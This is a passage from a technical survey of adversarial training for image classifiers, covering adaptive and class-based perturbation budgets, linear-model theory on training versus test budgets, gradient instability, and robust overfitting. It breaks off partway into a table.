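Because tanh rises quickly from −1 to +1 around zero, the rule leaves the budget essentially unchanged at 8 for about seven-eighths of the batch. Counting from the least confident image, ranks below 8 get budgets near 4, and ranks above 120 get budgets near 12. The paper describes the ranks as running from most to least confident, but the formula would then do the opposite of the stated intention.

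DDG also changes the labels, starting from a softened label that gives each wrong class a small share. When the model misclassifies an attacked image, DDG raises the target for the correct class and lowers the target for the likeliest wrong class. For example, with ten classes and 80% of the weight reserved for the true class, the softened label gives that class 0.82 and every other class 0.02. If batch accuracy is 60%, a misclassified image gets 1.14 for the true class and −0.08 for the likeliest wrong one, so the targets are no longer ordinary probabilities. A third component penalises differences between the model's outputs before and after the single attack step.

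Zhao and colleagues removed each component in turn. These are percent accuracies at the checkpoint with the best PGD result.

| Version | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | C&W, 20 steps | Self-tuning PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 | 59.48 |
| Without varied budgets | 81.70 | 59.54 | 49.58 | 57.46 |
| Without label adjustment | 80.38 | 58.21 | 50.87 | 57.03 |
| Without the output penalty | 84.32 | 58.71 | 49.08 | 57.11 |

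Varying the budgets added 0.9 points under ten-step PGD and 0.3 under C&W. The label adjustment added 2.2 points under PGD but subtracted 1.0 under C&W. In a second set of results, which the paper labels as averages, varying the budgets made almost no difference under ten-step PGD (59.70% with it and 59.79% without).

More of the PGD gain therefore comes from the labels than from the budgets, and it may not be real robustness. TDAT, the fixed-budget method on which DDG builds, reached 55.41% accuracy under fifty-step PGD, and the full DDG method reached 59.33%. Under AutoAttack the two were almost equal, at 48.06% and 48.08%. The AutoAttack gain was larger at the last epoch, 0.8 points, so DDG may make training a little more stable. On CIFAR-100, the best checkpoints were also nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 26.61% for TDAT and 26.54% for DDG.

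Another experiment points to the labels. When the researchers raised the penalty on the most likely wrong class from zero to 1.4 times its usual value, accuracy against PGD rose from 58.77% to 60.65%, while accuracy against C&W fell from 51.02% to 50.02%. They attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since PGD pushes an image away from the correct class in general, whereas C&W targets the easiest wrong class to reach. All these runs used the same budget rule. The ablation doesn't include AutoAttack tests of each component, which would settle how much the varied budgets contribute.

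### Larger budgets for rare classes

In many datasets a few classes have most of the images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, set the budget for each class according to its size. A model trained on such data tends to favour the large classes, which puts the decision boundary too close to the rare ones. Larger attacks on the rare classes and smaller attacks on the common ones should push it back. With K_y as the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, their rule is

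$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}.$$

P(y′) is the share of images in class y′, and α controls how much the budgets differ. The denominator keeps the average budget over all images at ε, so any effect comes from redistributing the budget. For example, take ten classes where each is smaller than the last by a constant factor and the largest is 50 times the size of the smallest. With α = 0.3 and ε = 8/255, the largest class gets a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest gets about 12.9/255.

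The full method, RobustLT, also includes a warm-up that raises every class's budget from zero over the first part of training. Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six existing training methods and tested them on a version of CIFAR-10 with a 50-to-1 imbalance. AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, averaged over the classes, rose for all six, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. For standard adversarial training, it rose from 26.15% to 27.49%, and clean accuracy rose from 58.25% to 61.59%. The largest gain, from 34.57% to 37.49%, was for a method whose loss already compensates for class sizes, so redistributing the budget seems to help beyond what adjusting the loss achieves.

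The warm-up makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the class rule. Zhang and colleagues varied α and the warm-up length separately and found that each could raise accuracy under PGD, but too large an α or too long a warm-up lowered robustness. They don't give AutoAttack results for the class rule alone. However, a warm-up by itself did not improve AutoAttack accuracy in Pang and colleagues' experiments on balanced CIFAR-10, so it is less likely to account for the whole gain here. This gain was smaller on ResNet-18 than on the wide network.

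The rule doesn't apply to a balanced dataset, where every K_y is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. It also conflicts with DDG's rule on imbalanced data, where a model is often least confident about images from rare classes. DDG would lower the budgets of many of those images, while RobustLT would raise them. Each paper reports a benefit on its own kind of data, and neither compares the two rules on the same training set.

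## Proofs in linear models: when the best training budget differs from the test budget

Changing the training budget of a deep network also changes factors such as how well the attack finds the worst perturbation and how far training progresses. Linear classifiers avoid most of these complications because a formula gives their worst perturbation exactly. In these models, the best training budget can be zero, above the test budget, or anywhere in a wide range, depending on the amount of training data and whether the attack mainly affects useful features or noise.

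### The attack as a penalty on the weights

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of the input x's features, each multiplied by its weight in θ. With classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the example's margin is y⟨θ, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so the strongest attack lowers the margin most.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack can move every feature by ε. Its best choice is to move each one by the full amount against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a budget in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, Hölder's inequality gives the general result:

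$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(y\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\bigr)=L\bigl(y\langle\theta,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\bigr),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The quantity ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the ℓ2 norm, which is its own dual. For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change across all features, it is the largest absolute weight.

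Suppose the weights are 3, −1 and 0.5, the input is (2, −1, 0) and its label is +1, so the margin is 7. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 changes the input to (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) and lowers the margin to 4.75. The drop of 2.25 is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, 4.5. An ℓ2 attack with the same ε lowers the margin by only 1.6. Dividing the original margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, which Ding and colleagues call the margin.

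Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no attack algorithm. It minimises the ordinary loss after subtracting ε_train‖θ‖_q from every margin. This closely resembles regularisation, which penalises large weights to make a model rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the two are identical if every training example still has a positive loss, because the objective is then the ordinary hinge loss plus ε_train‖θ‖_q. Examples whose margins are large enough to give zero loss even under attack add no penalty.

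The best strength for a regulariser depends on the data. A stronger penalty usually helps when features are noisy and examples are few, but penalising weights that carry real information can do harm. The training budget determines the classifier's weights, and the test budget then determines how much an attack subtracts from its margins. Nothing in the algebra requires the best training budget to equal the test budget.

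### An attack on the only useful feature

Clarysse and colleagues chose a setting where the penalty applies only to the useful weight. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals yr/2, so it determines the label, and the other d − 1 features are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attack may change only the first feature, by up to ε < r/2. It can bring the two classes closer together but can't swap them, so a classifier that used only the first feature would never make a mistake, even under attack.

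They call this a directed attack because it uses its budget on the information that separates the classes. In the formula above, ε‖θ‖_q becomes ε|θ₁|, where θ₁ is the weight on the first feature, so the weights on the noise features are not penalized.

With unlimited data, training would find the perfect classifier, because the noise would not help fit the labels. But the theorem concerns training sets with fewer than d − 1 examples, where some combination of the noise features always separates the examples too. Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually reaches the classifier that maximises the smallest training margin for weights of a fixed length, and this classifier uses both the signal and the noise.

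The proof uses the fact that adversarial training here gives the same result as moving every training example towards the true boundary by ε_train and then training normally. Let γ be the largest margin that unit-length weights on the noise features can achieve for every training example at once. The final weights are proportional to r/2 − ε_train on the first feature and γ along the noise direction. A larger training budget therefore shrinks the signal weight without changing the noise weight.

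On an attacked test example, the first feature contributes (r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) to the margin, and the noise contributes a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σγ. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the robust error is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right).$$

This rises with ε_train for every permitted test budget, including zero. The best training budget is therefore zero in each case, and training at the test budget is worse than training at any smaller budget.

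The table covers a case with d = 1000 features, n = 50 examples, r = 12, σ = 1 and ε_test = 4.5. Because γ varies with the random training set, the table uses √((d − 1)/n) ≈ 4.47, the centre of the bounds that Clarysse and colleagues prove for γ.

| ε_train | Signal weight, with noise weight 4.47 | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 31 |

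Matched training raises the robust error from about 2% to 31%. With a probability of at least 95%, γ lies between about 3.1 and 5.9. Over that range, the robust error is between 0.2% and 6% for ordinary training and between 23% and 35% for matched training, so chance variation in γ doesn't explain the difference.

More data weakens the effect because many examples are harder to separate using noise alone. With 500 examples, the central value of γ falls to 1.41. Ordinary training then has almost no robust error, and matched training has about 6%. The gap can also narrow when data is extremely scarce, because ordinary training then fails to learn the signal too.

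Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓ1 attacks, which may alter any feature. An ℓ1 attack does the most damage by using its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. If the classes are far enough apart, that feature is the signal, and the result is the same. The proof doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks, which also penalize the weights given to noise.

### Standard error and susceptibility

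Robust error is at most the sum of standard error and susceptibility. Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and susceptibility is the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change. Adversarial training aims to reduce susceptibility, and Clarysse and colleagues attribute its failure to standard error rising by more than susceptibility falls.

In the example above, raising the training budget from 0 to 4.5 increases both standard error, from almost 0 to 2%, and susceptibility, from 2% to 31%, so the example doesn't show that trade-off. With a budget of 0, the classifier is already close to the perfect one, which no permitted attack can fool, and training with attacks moves it away.

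The trade-off appears when the classes are closer together. The paper also considers r = 6 and ε_test = 2.5, with the same numbers of features and examples. With the central value of γ, the formulas give these percentages:

| ε_train | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| 2.5 | 37 | 21 | 48 |

Susceptibility rises slightly and then falls steeply, because the classifier has nearly stopped using the first feature and changing that feature has less effect. A classifier that ignored the first feature completely would have no susceptibility, but it would be wrong half the time. A drop in the number of predictions that an attack can change is therefore not evidence of a better model.

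### Masks, lighting and blur on small image datasets

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in image models, using attacks that hide or degrade the object itself. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could place a black 2 × 2 pixel square anywhere in the image. They tested every position, so they measured robust error exactly. A full search would have made training too slow, so during training they used the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tried only those.

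Adversarial training gave a ResNet-18 a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, but a lower error on larger subsets. The table shows error percentages for four other networks trained on 500 images (50 per class).

| Network | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, adversarial | Susceptibility, ordinary | Susceptibility, adversarial | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, adversarial |
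|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44 | 52 | 50 | 40 | 64 | 66 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 45 | 62 | 68 |
| VGG-11 | 40 | 48 | 43 | 34 | 55 | 63 |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 50 | 48 | 42 | 60 | 65 |

All four networks follow the predicted pattern: adversarial training lowered susceptibility by 2 to 10 points, raised standard error by 8 or 9, and raised robust error by 2 to 8. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each kind of training to minimize robust error on held-out images. This is fair to both, but it means the models differ in more than the attack. The ordinary models used a weight decay of 0.01 to 0.03, and the adversarial ones used 0.0001. The table also doesn't report how much results varied between runs, which matters most for the 2-point difference on ResNet-34.

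A related experiment kept the mask at 2 × 2 pixels and varied the number of positions the training attack tried. A more thorough search lowered susceptibility but raised standard error by more, so robust error went up. Since the budget stayed the same, this result supports training with a less well optimised attack rather than a smaller one. That agrees with Kinfu and Vidal's advice to use a sub-optimal attack in training, but only for small datasets and attacks that cover part of the object.

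The other main experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One attack darkened or brightened only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With 20 training images, robust error rose as the training budget grew. Adversarial training was worse than ordinary training up to about 200 images. With more images it was better, because susceptibility fell by more than standard error rose.

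Another attack blurred the bird as if it were moving. With this attack, adversarial training was slightly harmful with 20 images but helped with 50. The number of images needed for adversarial training to help therefore varies a lot between attacks, even for the same network and birds.

Robust overfitting could explain the harm, because all these models fitted their training sets completely. To check this, the researchers stopped each run at its lowest robust error on held-out images. With 20 images and the lighting attack, early stopping narrowed the gap, but adversarial training still had an average robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training.

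They also trained a linear classifier on 300 infrared photographs to distinguish two hand gestures, again with black squares as the attack. Robust error rose with the size of the squares used in training. Because the model was linear, they could display its weights as an image, which showed that the adversarially trained versions put more weight on the background. This is the closest match to the mechanism in the proof, where training shifts weight from signal to noise.

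For each CIFAR-10 sample size, the researchers drew one subset and repeated the training with different random seeds. The reported variation therefore leaves out the effect of which images were drawn, which can be large when there are only a few hundred. The linear theorem doesn't have this limitation.

### When the signal is spread over many features

Ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks can change every feature, so analysing them requires a different model. In one such model, each input is its class centre (μ for one class, −μ for the other) plus Gaussian noise, and every feature usually carries a little of the signal. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) and *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derive exact formulas for the accuracy of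 adversarially trained linear classifiers on such data.

Their results hold in the limit where the number of training examples and the number of features both grow to infinity, with a fixed number κ of examples per feature. In that limit, the accuracy depends on only a few numbers, which can be found by solving a much smaller optimisation problem. Simulations with a few hundred features already agree closely with the formulas.

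If each feature has noise with standard deviation 1, a classifier with weights θ has a robust accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\langle\mu,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\theta\|_q}{\|\theta\|_2}\right).$$

For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm, so the expression in brackets becomes ⟨μ, θ⟩/‖θ‖₂ − ε_test. The test budget subtracts the same amount for every classifier, so the best classifier at any test budget, including zero, is the one whose weights point most nearly along μ. The best ℓ2 training budget in this model therefore doesn't depend on the test budget.

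The effect of the training budget depends on whether the data is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every permitted perturbation. If it is, gradient descent again maximises the smallest margin for weights of a fixed length. An ℓ2 attack subtracts ε_train times that length from every margin, and subtracting the same constant from every margin doesn't change which classifier maximises the smallest one. The training budget therefore doesn't affect the final predictions, on clean or attacked inputs.

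Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculated where separability ends. If μ has length 1, their ℓ2 formula for the critical number of examples per feature can be written as

$$\kappa_*=\max_{-1<c<1}\frac{1-c^2}{\mathbb E\left[(g+\varepsilon-c)_+^2\right]},$$

where g is a standard normal variable, c is the cosine of the angle between the weights and μ, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Without an attack, the data is separable up to about 3.7 examples per feature. At a budget of 0.5 the limit falls to about 1.5. With two examples per feature, increasing the budget from zero has no effect until it reaches about a third, where the data stops being separable.

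Beyond that point, a larger ℓ2 budget helps. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that clean accuracy rises with the training budget on non-separable data, and the formula above implies that robust accuracy at a fixed test budget does too. In Taheri and colleagues' calculations with the hinge loss, a larger training budget always improved robust accuracy. The regularisation view offers an explanation. Near the largest usable budget, almost every example has a positive hinge loss, and the weights point along the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This average is a natural estimate of μ, and it uses all the examples instead of only those near the boundary.

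### Larger ℓ∞ budgets when data is short

For ℓ∞ attacks, the best training budget is finite and depends on the amount of data. Taheri and colleagues calculated robust error for test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9, in units of the typical size of a single feature's class mean. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, and it shrank as the number of examples per feature grew.

The opposite happens under the directed attack, where having less data makes larger budgets more harmful. The dual norm explains the difference. A directed attack penalises only the weight on the signal, while an ℓ∞ attack penalises the weight on every feature, including weights that mostly fit noise. With few examples there is more noise to suppress, so a stronger ℓ∞ penalty helps more than it hurts.

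If the training budget acts as a regulariser, the result may also depend on how little other regularisation was used. Taheri and colleagues included a ridge penalty, a separate penalty on the squared weights, but fixed it at a very small value, 0.0001. The training budget was therefore the only substantial regulariser. With a well-tuned ridge penalty, the best training budget might be closer to the test budget or further from it. A fair comparison would tune both the ridge penalty and the training budget for each amount of data.

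Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's curves give indirect evidence that training with a larger budget than the test budget can improve robust accuracy. The evidence is indirect because each point on a curve uses the same budget for training and testing. For ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy first falls as this shared budget grows, but at some values of κ it later rises again over a range of budgets. As an invented example, suppose training and testing at 0.6 gives 62%, while training and testing at 0.8 gives 64%. The model trained at 0.8 must also score at least 64% when tested at 0.6, because a smaller attack can't do more damage to the same model, so it beats the model trained at 0.6. Wherever the curve rises, some training budget above the test budget is better than the matched one.

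As the budget grows in ℓ∞ training, clean accuracy falls while the data is still robustly separable, rises once it no longer is, and eventually falls again. On separable data, ℓ1 training also lowers clean accuracy, whereas ℓ2 training leaves it unchanged. A rule for choosing the budget in one norm may therefore fail in another, even with the same data and kind of classifier.

Whether adversarial training helps also depends on how the labels are generated. Taheri and colleagues also studied inputs drawn from a single Gaussian cloud and labelled by which side of a flat boundary through its centre they fall on. Many inputs lie close to the boundary, where even a small attack succeeds. For a fixed number of examples per feature, adversarial training made no noticeable difference to robust error, whichever budget they used.

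### Unlimited data

With unlimited data, regularisation has no sampling noise left to suppress, and the choice of training budget can stop affecting robust error. Taheri and colleagues prove this for ℓ2 attacks in the two-centre model, with μ of length 1 and equal, independent noise in every feature. They assume that training uses the exponential loss, exp(−margin), without a ridge penalty, and that the training and test budgets are both below 1. Every training budget below 1 then gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve.

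The calculation is short. Averaging the worst-case exponential loss over the Gaussian noise gives

$$\exp\left(\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\|\theta\|_2-\langle\mu,\theta\rangle+\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\right).$$

For weights of a given length, this is smallest when they point along μ, and the best length is 1 − ε_train. The training budget changes only the length of the weights, which doesn't affect the sign of the output, so at a test budget of 0.5 the robust error is about 31% whether the training budget is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. At a training budget of 1 or more, the best weights are all zero, so the model can't separate the classes.

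For ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, the same calculation shows that the best training budget equals the test budget. The penalty in the exponent becomes ε_train‖θ‖₁, and the best weight on each feature is its class mean moved towards zero by ε_train, stopping at zero. With two features whose means are 0.8 and 0.6, a budget of 0.2 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.1. The larger budget makes the classifier rely more heavily on the stronger feature. The weights that maximise robust accuracy have the same form, with ε_test in place of ε_train, so training with ε_train = ε_test produces them. This fits the finding that the best ℓ∞ budget starts above the test budget and falls as data increases.

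### From linear classifiers to deep networks

None of these theorems applies to a deep network. The dual-norm formula is exact only when the output is linear in the input. If a network's loss is nearly linear within a small budget, the attack raises it by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the input, so adversarial training resembles a penalty on that norm. Taheri and colleagues suggest that such an approximation could extend their analysis to more complicated models, but they don't attempt the extension. At 8/255 the approximation is poor. If the loss were linear, a single gradient step would find the worst perturbation, but twenty steps did clearly more damage than one to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

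The assumption of Gaussian data may matter less. Taheri and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with random values of +1 and −1, and their simulations still matched the formulas. They conjecture that the formulas hold for a wide class of distributions without extreme values. That class would still exclude natural images, whose pixels depend on one another in complicated ways.

Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to other models that fit the training data perfectly. They also suspect that per-example budgets and other standard remedies for lost clean accuracy would not work against directed attacks, because these attacks can target every useful feature. They test neither idea. Their evidence for deep networks comes from experiments on small datasets, with attacks that degrade the object.

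The ℓ∞ results fit the image experiments better. Sridhar and colleagues found that the best training budget on CIFAR-10 was usually above the test budget. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the gain from a larger budget shrank when they added extra training images. Taheri's calculations predict a change in that direction, though the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. Regularisation is only one possible cause. A larger budget might instead compensate for a training attack that misses the worst perturbations. Sweeping the training budget at several dataset sizes, and retuning the weight decay each time, would help distinguish these explanations.

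A shortage of data does not seem to explain Kinfu and Vidal's claim that smaller budgets work better on video, even though UCF101 has only about 94 training clips per class. They compared budgets using ℓ∞ attacks, for which larger budgets work better in the linear models when data is short. Their network had also already been trained on a much larger video collection. And in their cleanest comparison the matched budget beat the smaller one, so that comparison shows no advantage to explain.

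## Measurements taken during training: why large budgets cause trouble

In a linear model, a formula gives the worst perturbation and training can find the best weights exactly. Neither is true of deep networks, so a large budget can cause problems during training that the linear proofs don't cover. Researchers explain these problems in two main ways. One explanation is that a large budget makes the loss hard to minimise, so training stalls or ends at poor weights. The other is that training minimises the loss well, but the network fits its attacked training images too closely and does worse on new ones.

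### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful measurement is accuracy on attacked training images. It stays low if the loss is hard to minimise and climbs if the network is overfitting. Accuracy can also be high because the training attack may have become too weak to find the network's mistakes. Testing the same images with a stronger attack would show whether this has happened. The table lists the accuracy expected under each explanation.

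| Explanation | Training images, training attack | Training images, stronger attack | Test images, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is hard to minimise | Low | Low | Low |
| The network overfits | High | High | Low |
| The training attack is too weak | High | Low | Low |

A network may learn slowly at first and overfit later in the same run, so one measurement at the end of training isn't enough to show both.

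### How the budget makes gradients jump

Gradient descent works best when a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Liu and colleagues analysed how the budget affects this before they designed their warm-up schedules. They assume that the ordinary loss is smooth. Its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ times the distance between two sets of weights, and by at most L_θx times the distance between two inputs. For the worst-case loss ℒ_ε, they prove that

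$$\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

Ordinary training has only the L_θθ term, which shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights come together. Adversarial training adds the term 2εL_θx, which stays the same however close the weights are. It appears because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the permitted region to the other. Both attacked inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the gradient can differ between them by up to 2εL_θx.

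A model with one weight θ and one input x = 1 shows the jump. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. With a budget of 0.6, the attack lowers the input to 0.4 if θ is slightly negative and raises it to 1.6 if θ is slightly positive. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is half the attacked input, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With a budget of 1.2, the attacked inputs are −0.2 and 2.2, and the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The loss now falls as θ approaches zero from either side, so the best weight is zero and the model gives every input the same output. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget has this effect on any linear classifier.

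They also limit how often gradients can remain large late in training. After enough updates, the probability that the gradient's length exceeds γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4) for any γ of at least 2. For γ = 4, the bound is one third. This upper bound allows large gradients but doesn't prove that they occur.

### Gradients and sharpness on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and recorded the gradients during the first and last 2,000 weight updates. At the start, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and both the weights' distance from their starting point and the error on attacked training images changed more slowly. By the end, larger budgets gave larger gradients, a sign that the weights were still fluctuating, while ordinary training finished with gradients close to zero.

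Training a narrow network with a large budget can get permanently stuck. If every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image, no gradient passes back through that layer, and the layers after it receive no information about the image, so the network gives the same answer every time. Adversarial training makes this more likely because an attack cannot change an output that ignores the input.

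The researchers then measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. They estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which give the curvature in the directions where the loss bends most. These eigenvalues grew with the budget, even after the researchers adjusted for the overall scale of the loss.

They also tested the mechanism behind the bound by moving the weights a short distance in opposite directions and comparing the attacks computed at the two points. The attacks stayed similar and robust error didn't change when the weights moved along a random direction. Moving them along the most curved direction made the attacks differ much more and raised robust error steeply. This fits the idea that jumping attacks make the loss sharper. However, a direction that changes the network's behaviour a lot would change the attacks a lot in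 any case, so the test doesn't establish which causes which.

Sharpness doesn't clearly favour either kind of explanation, because it makes a loss harder to optimise, but sharp minima also tend to have larger generalisation gaps. The link between sharpness and generalisation is itself disputed, since rescaling the weights of some networks can make a minimum sharper without changing their predictions. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper on training small robust networks from larger ones, cites studies that trace robust overfitting both to sharp loss landscapes and to memorisation.

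### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarial training for too long can increase robust test error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The table gives robust test error in percent, so lower is better.

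| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best | Final | ℓ2 budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The "best" figures are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues picked the lowest error on the test set. The final ℓ∞ figure for ImageNet is also unreliable, since the error varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs. But the increases are too large and too widespread for these problems to explain.

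Training error falls on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which suggests that poor optimisation isn't the main problem there. The loss landscape may be rough, as Liu and colleagues found, but training still makes progress. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes to the network's size removed the overfitting. Weight penalties and most kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. With early stopping alone, ordinary PGD training matched the published result for TRADES, which had seemed a large advance.

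Measuring how overfitting depends on the budget requires keeping the dataset the same. The table compares different datasets, and its biggest increases are on ImageNet, where the budgets are smallest. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Overfitting was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets.

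A model whose robustness falls further from its best checkpoint isn't necessarily less robust at the end of training, since its best checkpoint may have been much better. In the budget sweep by Sridhar and colleagues, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 beat the one trained at 4/255 by 12.6 points at a test budget of 8/255. That gap is larger than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues' model lost to overfitting on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings differ, but it suggests that a smaller budget would lose more robustness than it saved by preventing overfitting.

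### Hard training images

Some training images may cause more overfitting than others. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a training run. They trained ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255 separately on the 10,000 easiest (lowest-loss) images, the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 random ones, with equal numbers from each class.

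Training on the easiest images produced no late decline in robust test accuracy. Random images produced the usual robust overfitting, and the hardest images produced a poor model with even worse overfitting. The effect grew with the budget. Ordinary training on images that are hard without an attack didn't fail this way, so the attack seems to matter as well as the images. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

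When the researchers trained on the full dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. The loss on the hardest images fell mostly late in training, while robust test error was rising. The timing fits their explanation but is weak evidence by itself, because both changes happened when the learning rate was low.

They also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A high value leaves more room for attacks. At a budget of 2/255, the estimate was 12 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest. At 8/255, it was 39 times as high. These are estimated upper bounds, which can be far from the true values.

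In their theorem about linear models, the gap in robust error between models trained on hard and easy data widens with ε only because the test attack gets stronger. The theorem concerns ℓ2 attacks on robustly separable data, where the training budget has no effect on the final classifier.

Liu and colleagues acted on this explanation by giving hard images less weight in a fast training method that reuses each image's earlier perturbations. A WideResNet trained this way reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with a published 44.48% for the original method. When they instead mixed each label with a running average of the network's own predictions, accuracy reached 51.17%. Reducing the weight tests more directly whether hard images cause the trouble, but it helped much less than changing the labels.

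When the researchers added images in order of difficulty, the extra data improved the model as long as training stopped early, so discarding the hard images isn't a good solution either.

### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

An attack may change what an image shows while the training procedure keeps the old label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this amounts to training with wrong labels, a well-known cause of overfitting. This can happen even when the old label is still mostly right. Suppose an attack makes a picture of a cat ambiguous, so that the right label is 90% cat and 10% dog. Keeping the label "cat" on many such pictures is like mislabelling a tenth of them.

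They derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p_e. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{\Lambda}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\eta}}.$$

N is the number of training images, and q is the average probability that an image's label is correct, so unambiguous data has a q near 1. Λ limits how fast the true class probabilities change with the input, and σ_m and σ_M limit their curvature. For small budgets, the bound rises with ε, and faster when the data is more ambiguous. For larger budgets, the ε² term dominates and the bound becomes uninformative. The proof also requires σ_m to be positive, meaning that the correct class's probability curves upward in every direction around each image, which is a strong assumption about real photographs.

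Their experiments are more persuasive. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a robust network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images with ordinary training. With a budget of 16/255, this network clearly overfitted, while one trained on the clean images didn't. Gaussian noise produced no overfitting even at 80/255, which they chose to make the test error similar. Because the attacked images never changed, the jumping gradients described by Liu and colleagues can't have caused this overfitting. But they used twice the usual budget and a tenth of the usual data, so the effect may be weaker in normal training.

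Overfitting grew with the budget in adversarial training on a similar subset. It shrank when Dong and colleagues kept only images that a group of networks classified confidently, but the hard-image explanation would also account for that decrease.

For their main intervention, they first trained a robust network and used its predictions to label the attacked images for a second one. Each new label is a weighted mixture of about 80% the first network's softened prediction and the rest the original label. They chose the proportions by how well the mixture predicted the labels of attacked validation images. The table gives the percent accuracy of a pre-activation ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, under AutoAttack at 8/255.

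| Dataset | Original labels, best | Original labels, last | New labels, best | New labels, last |
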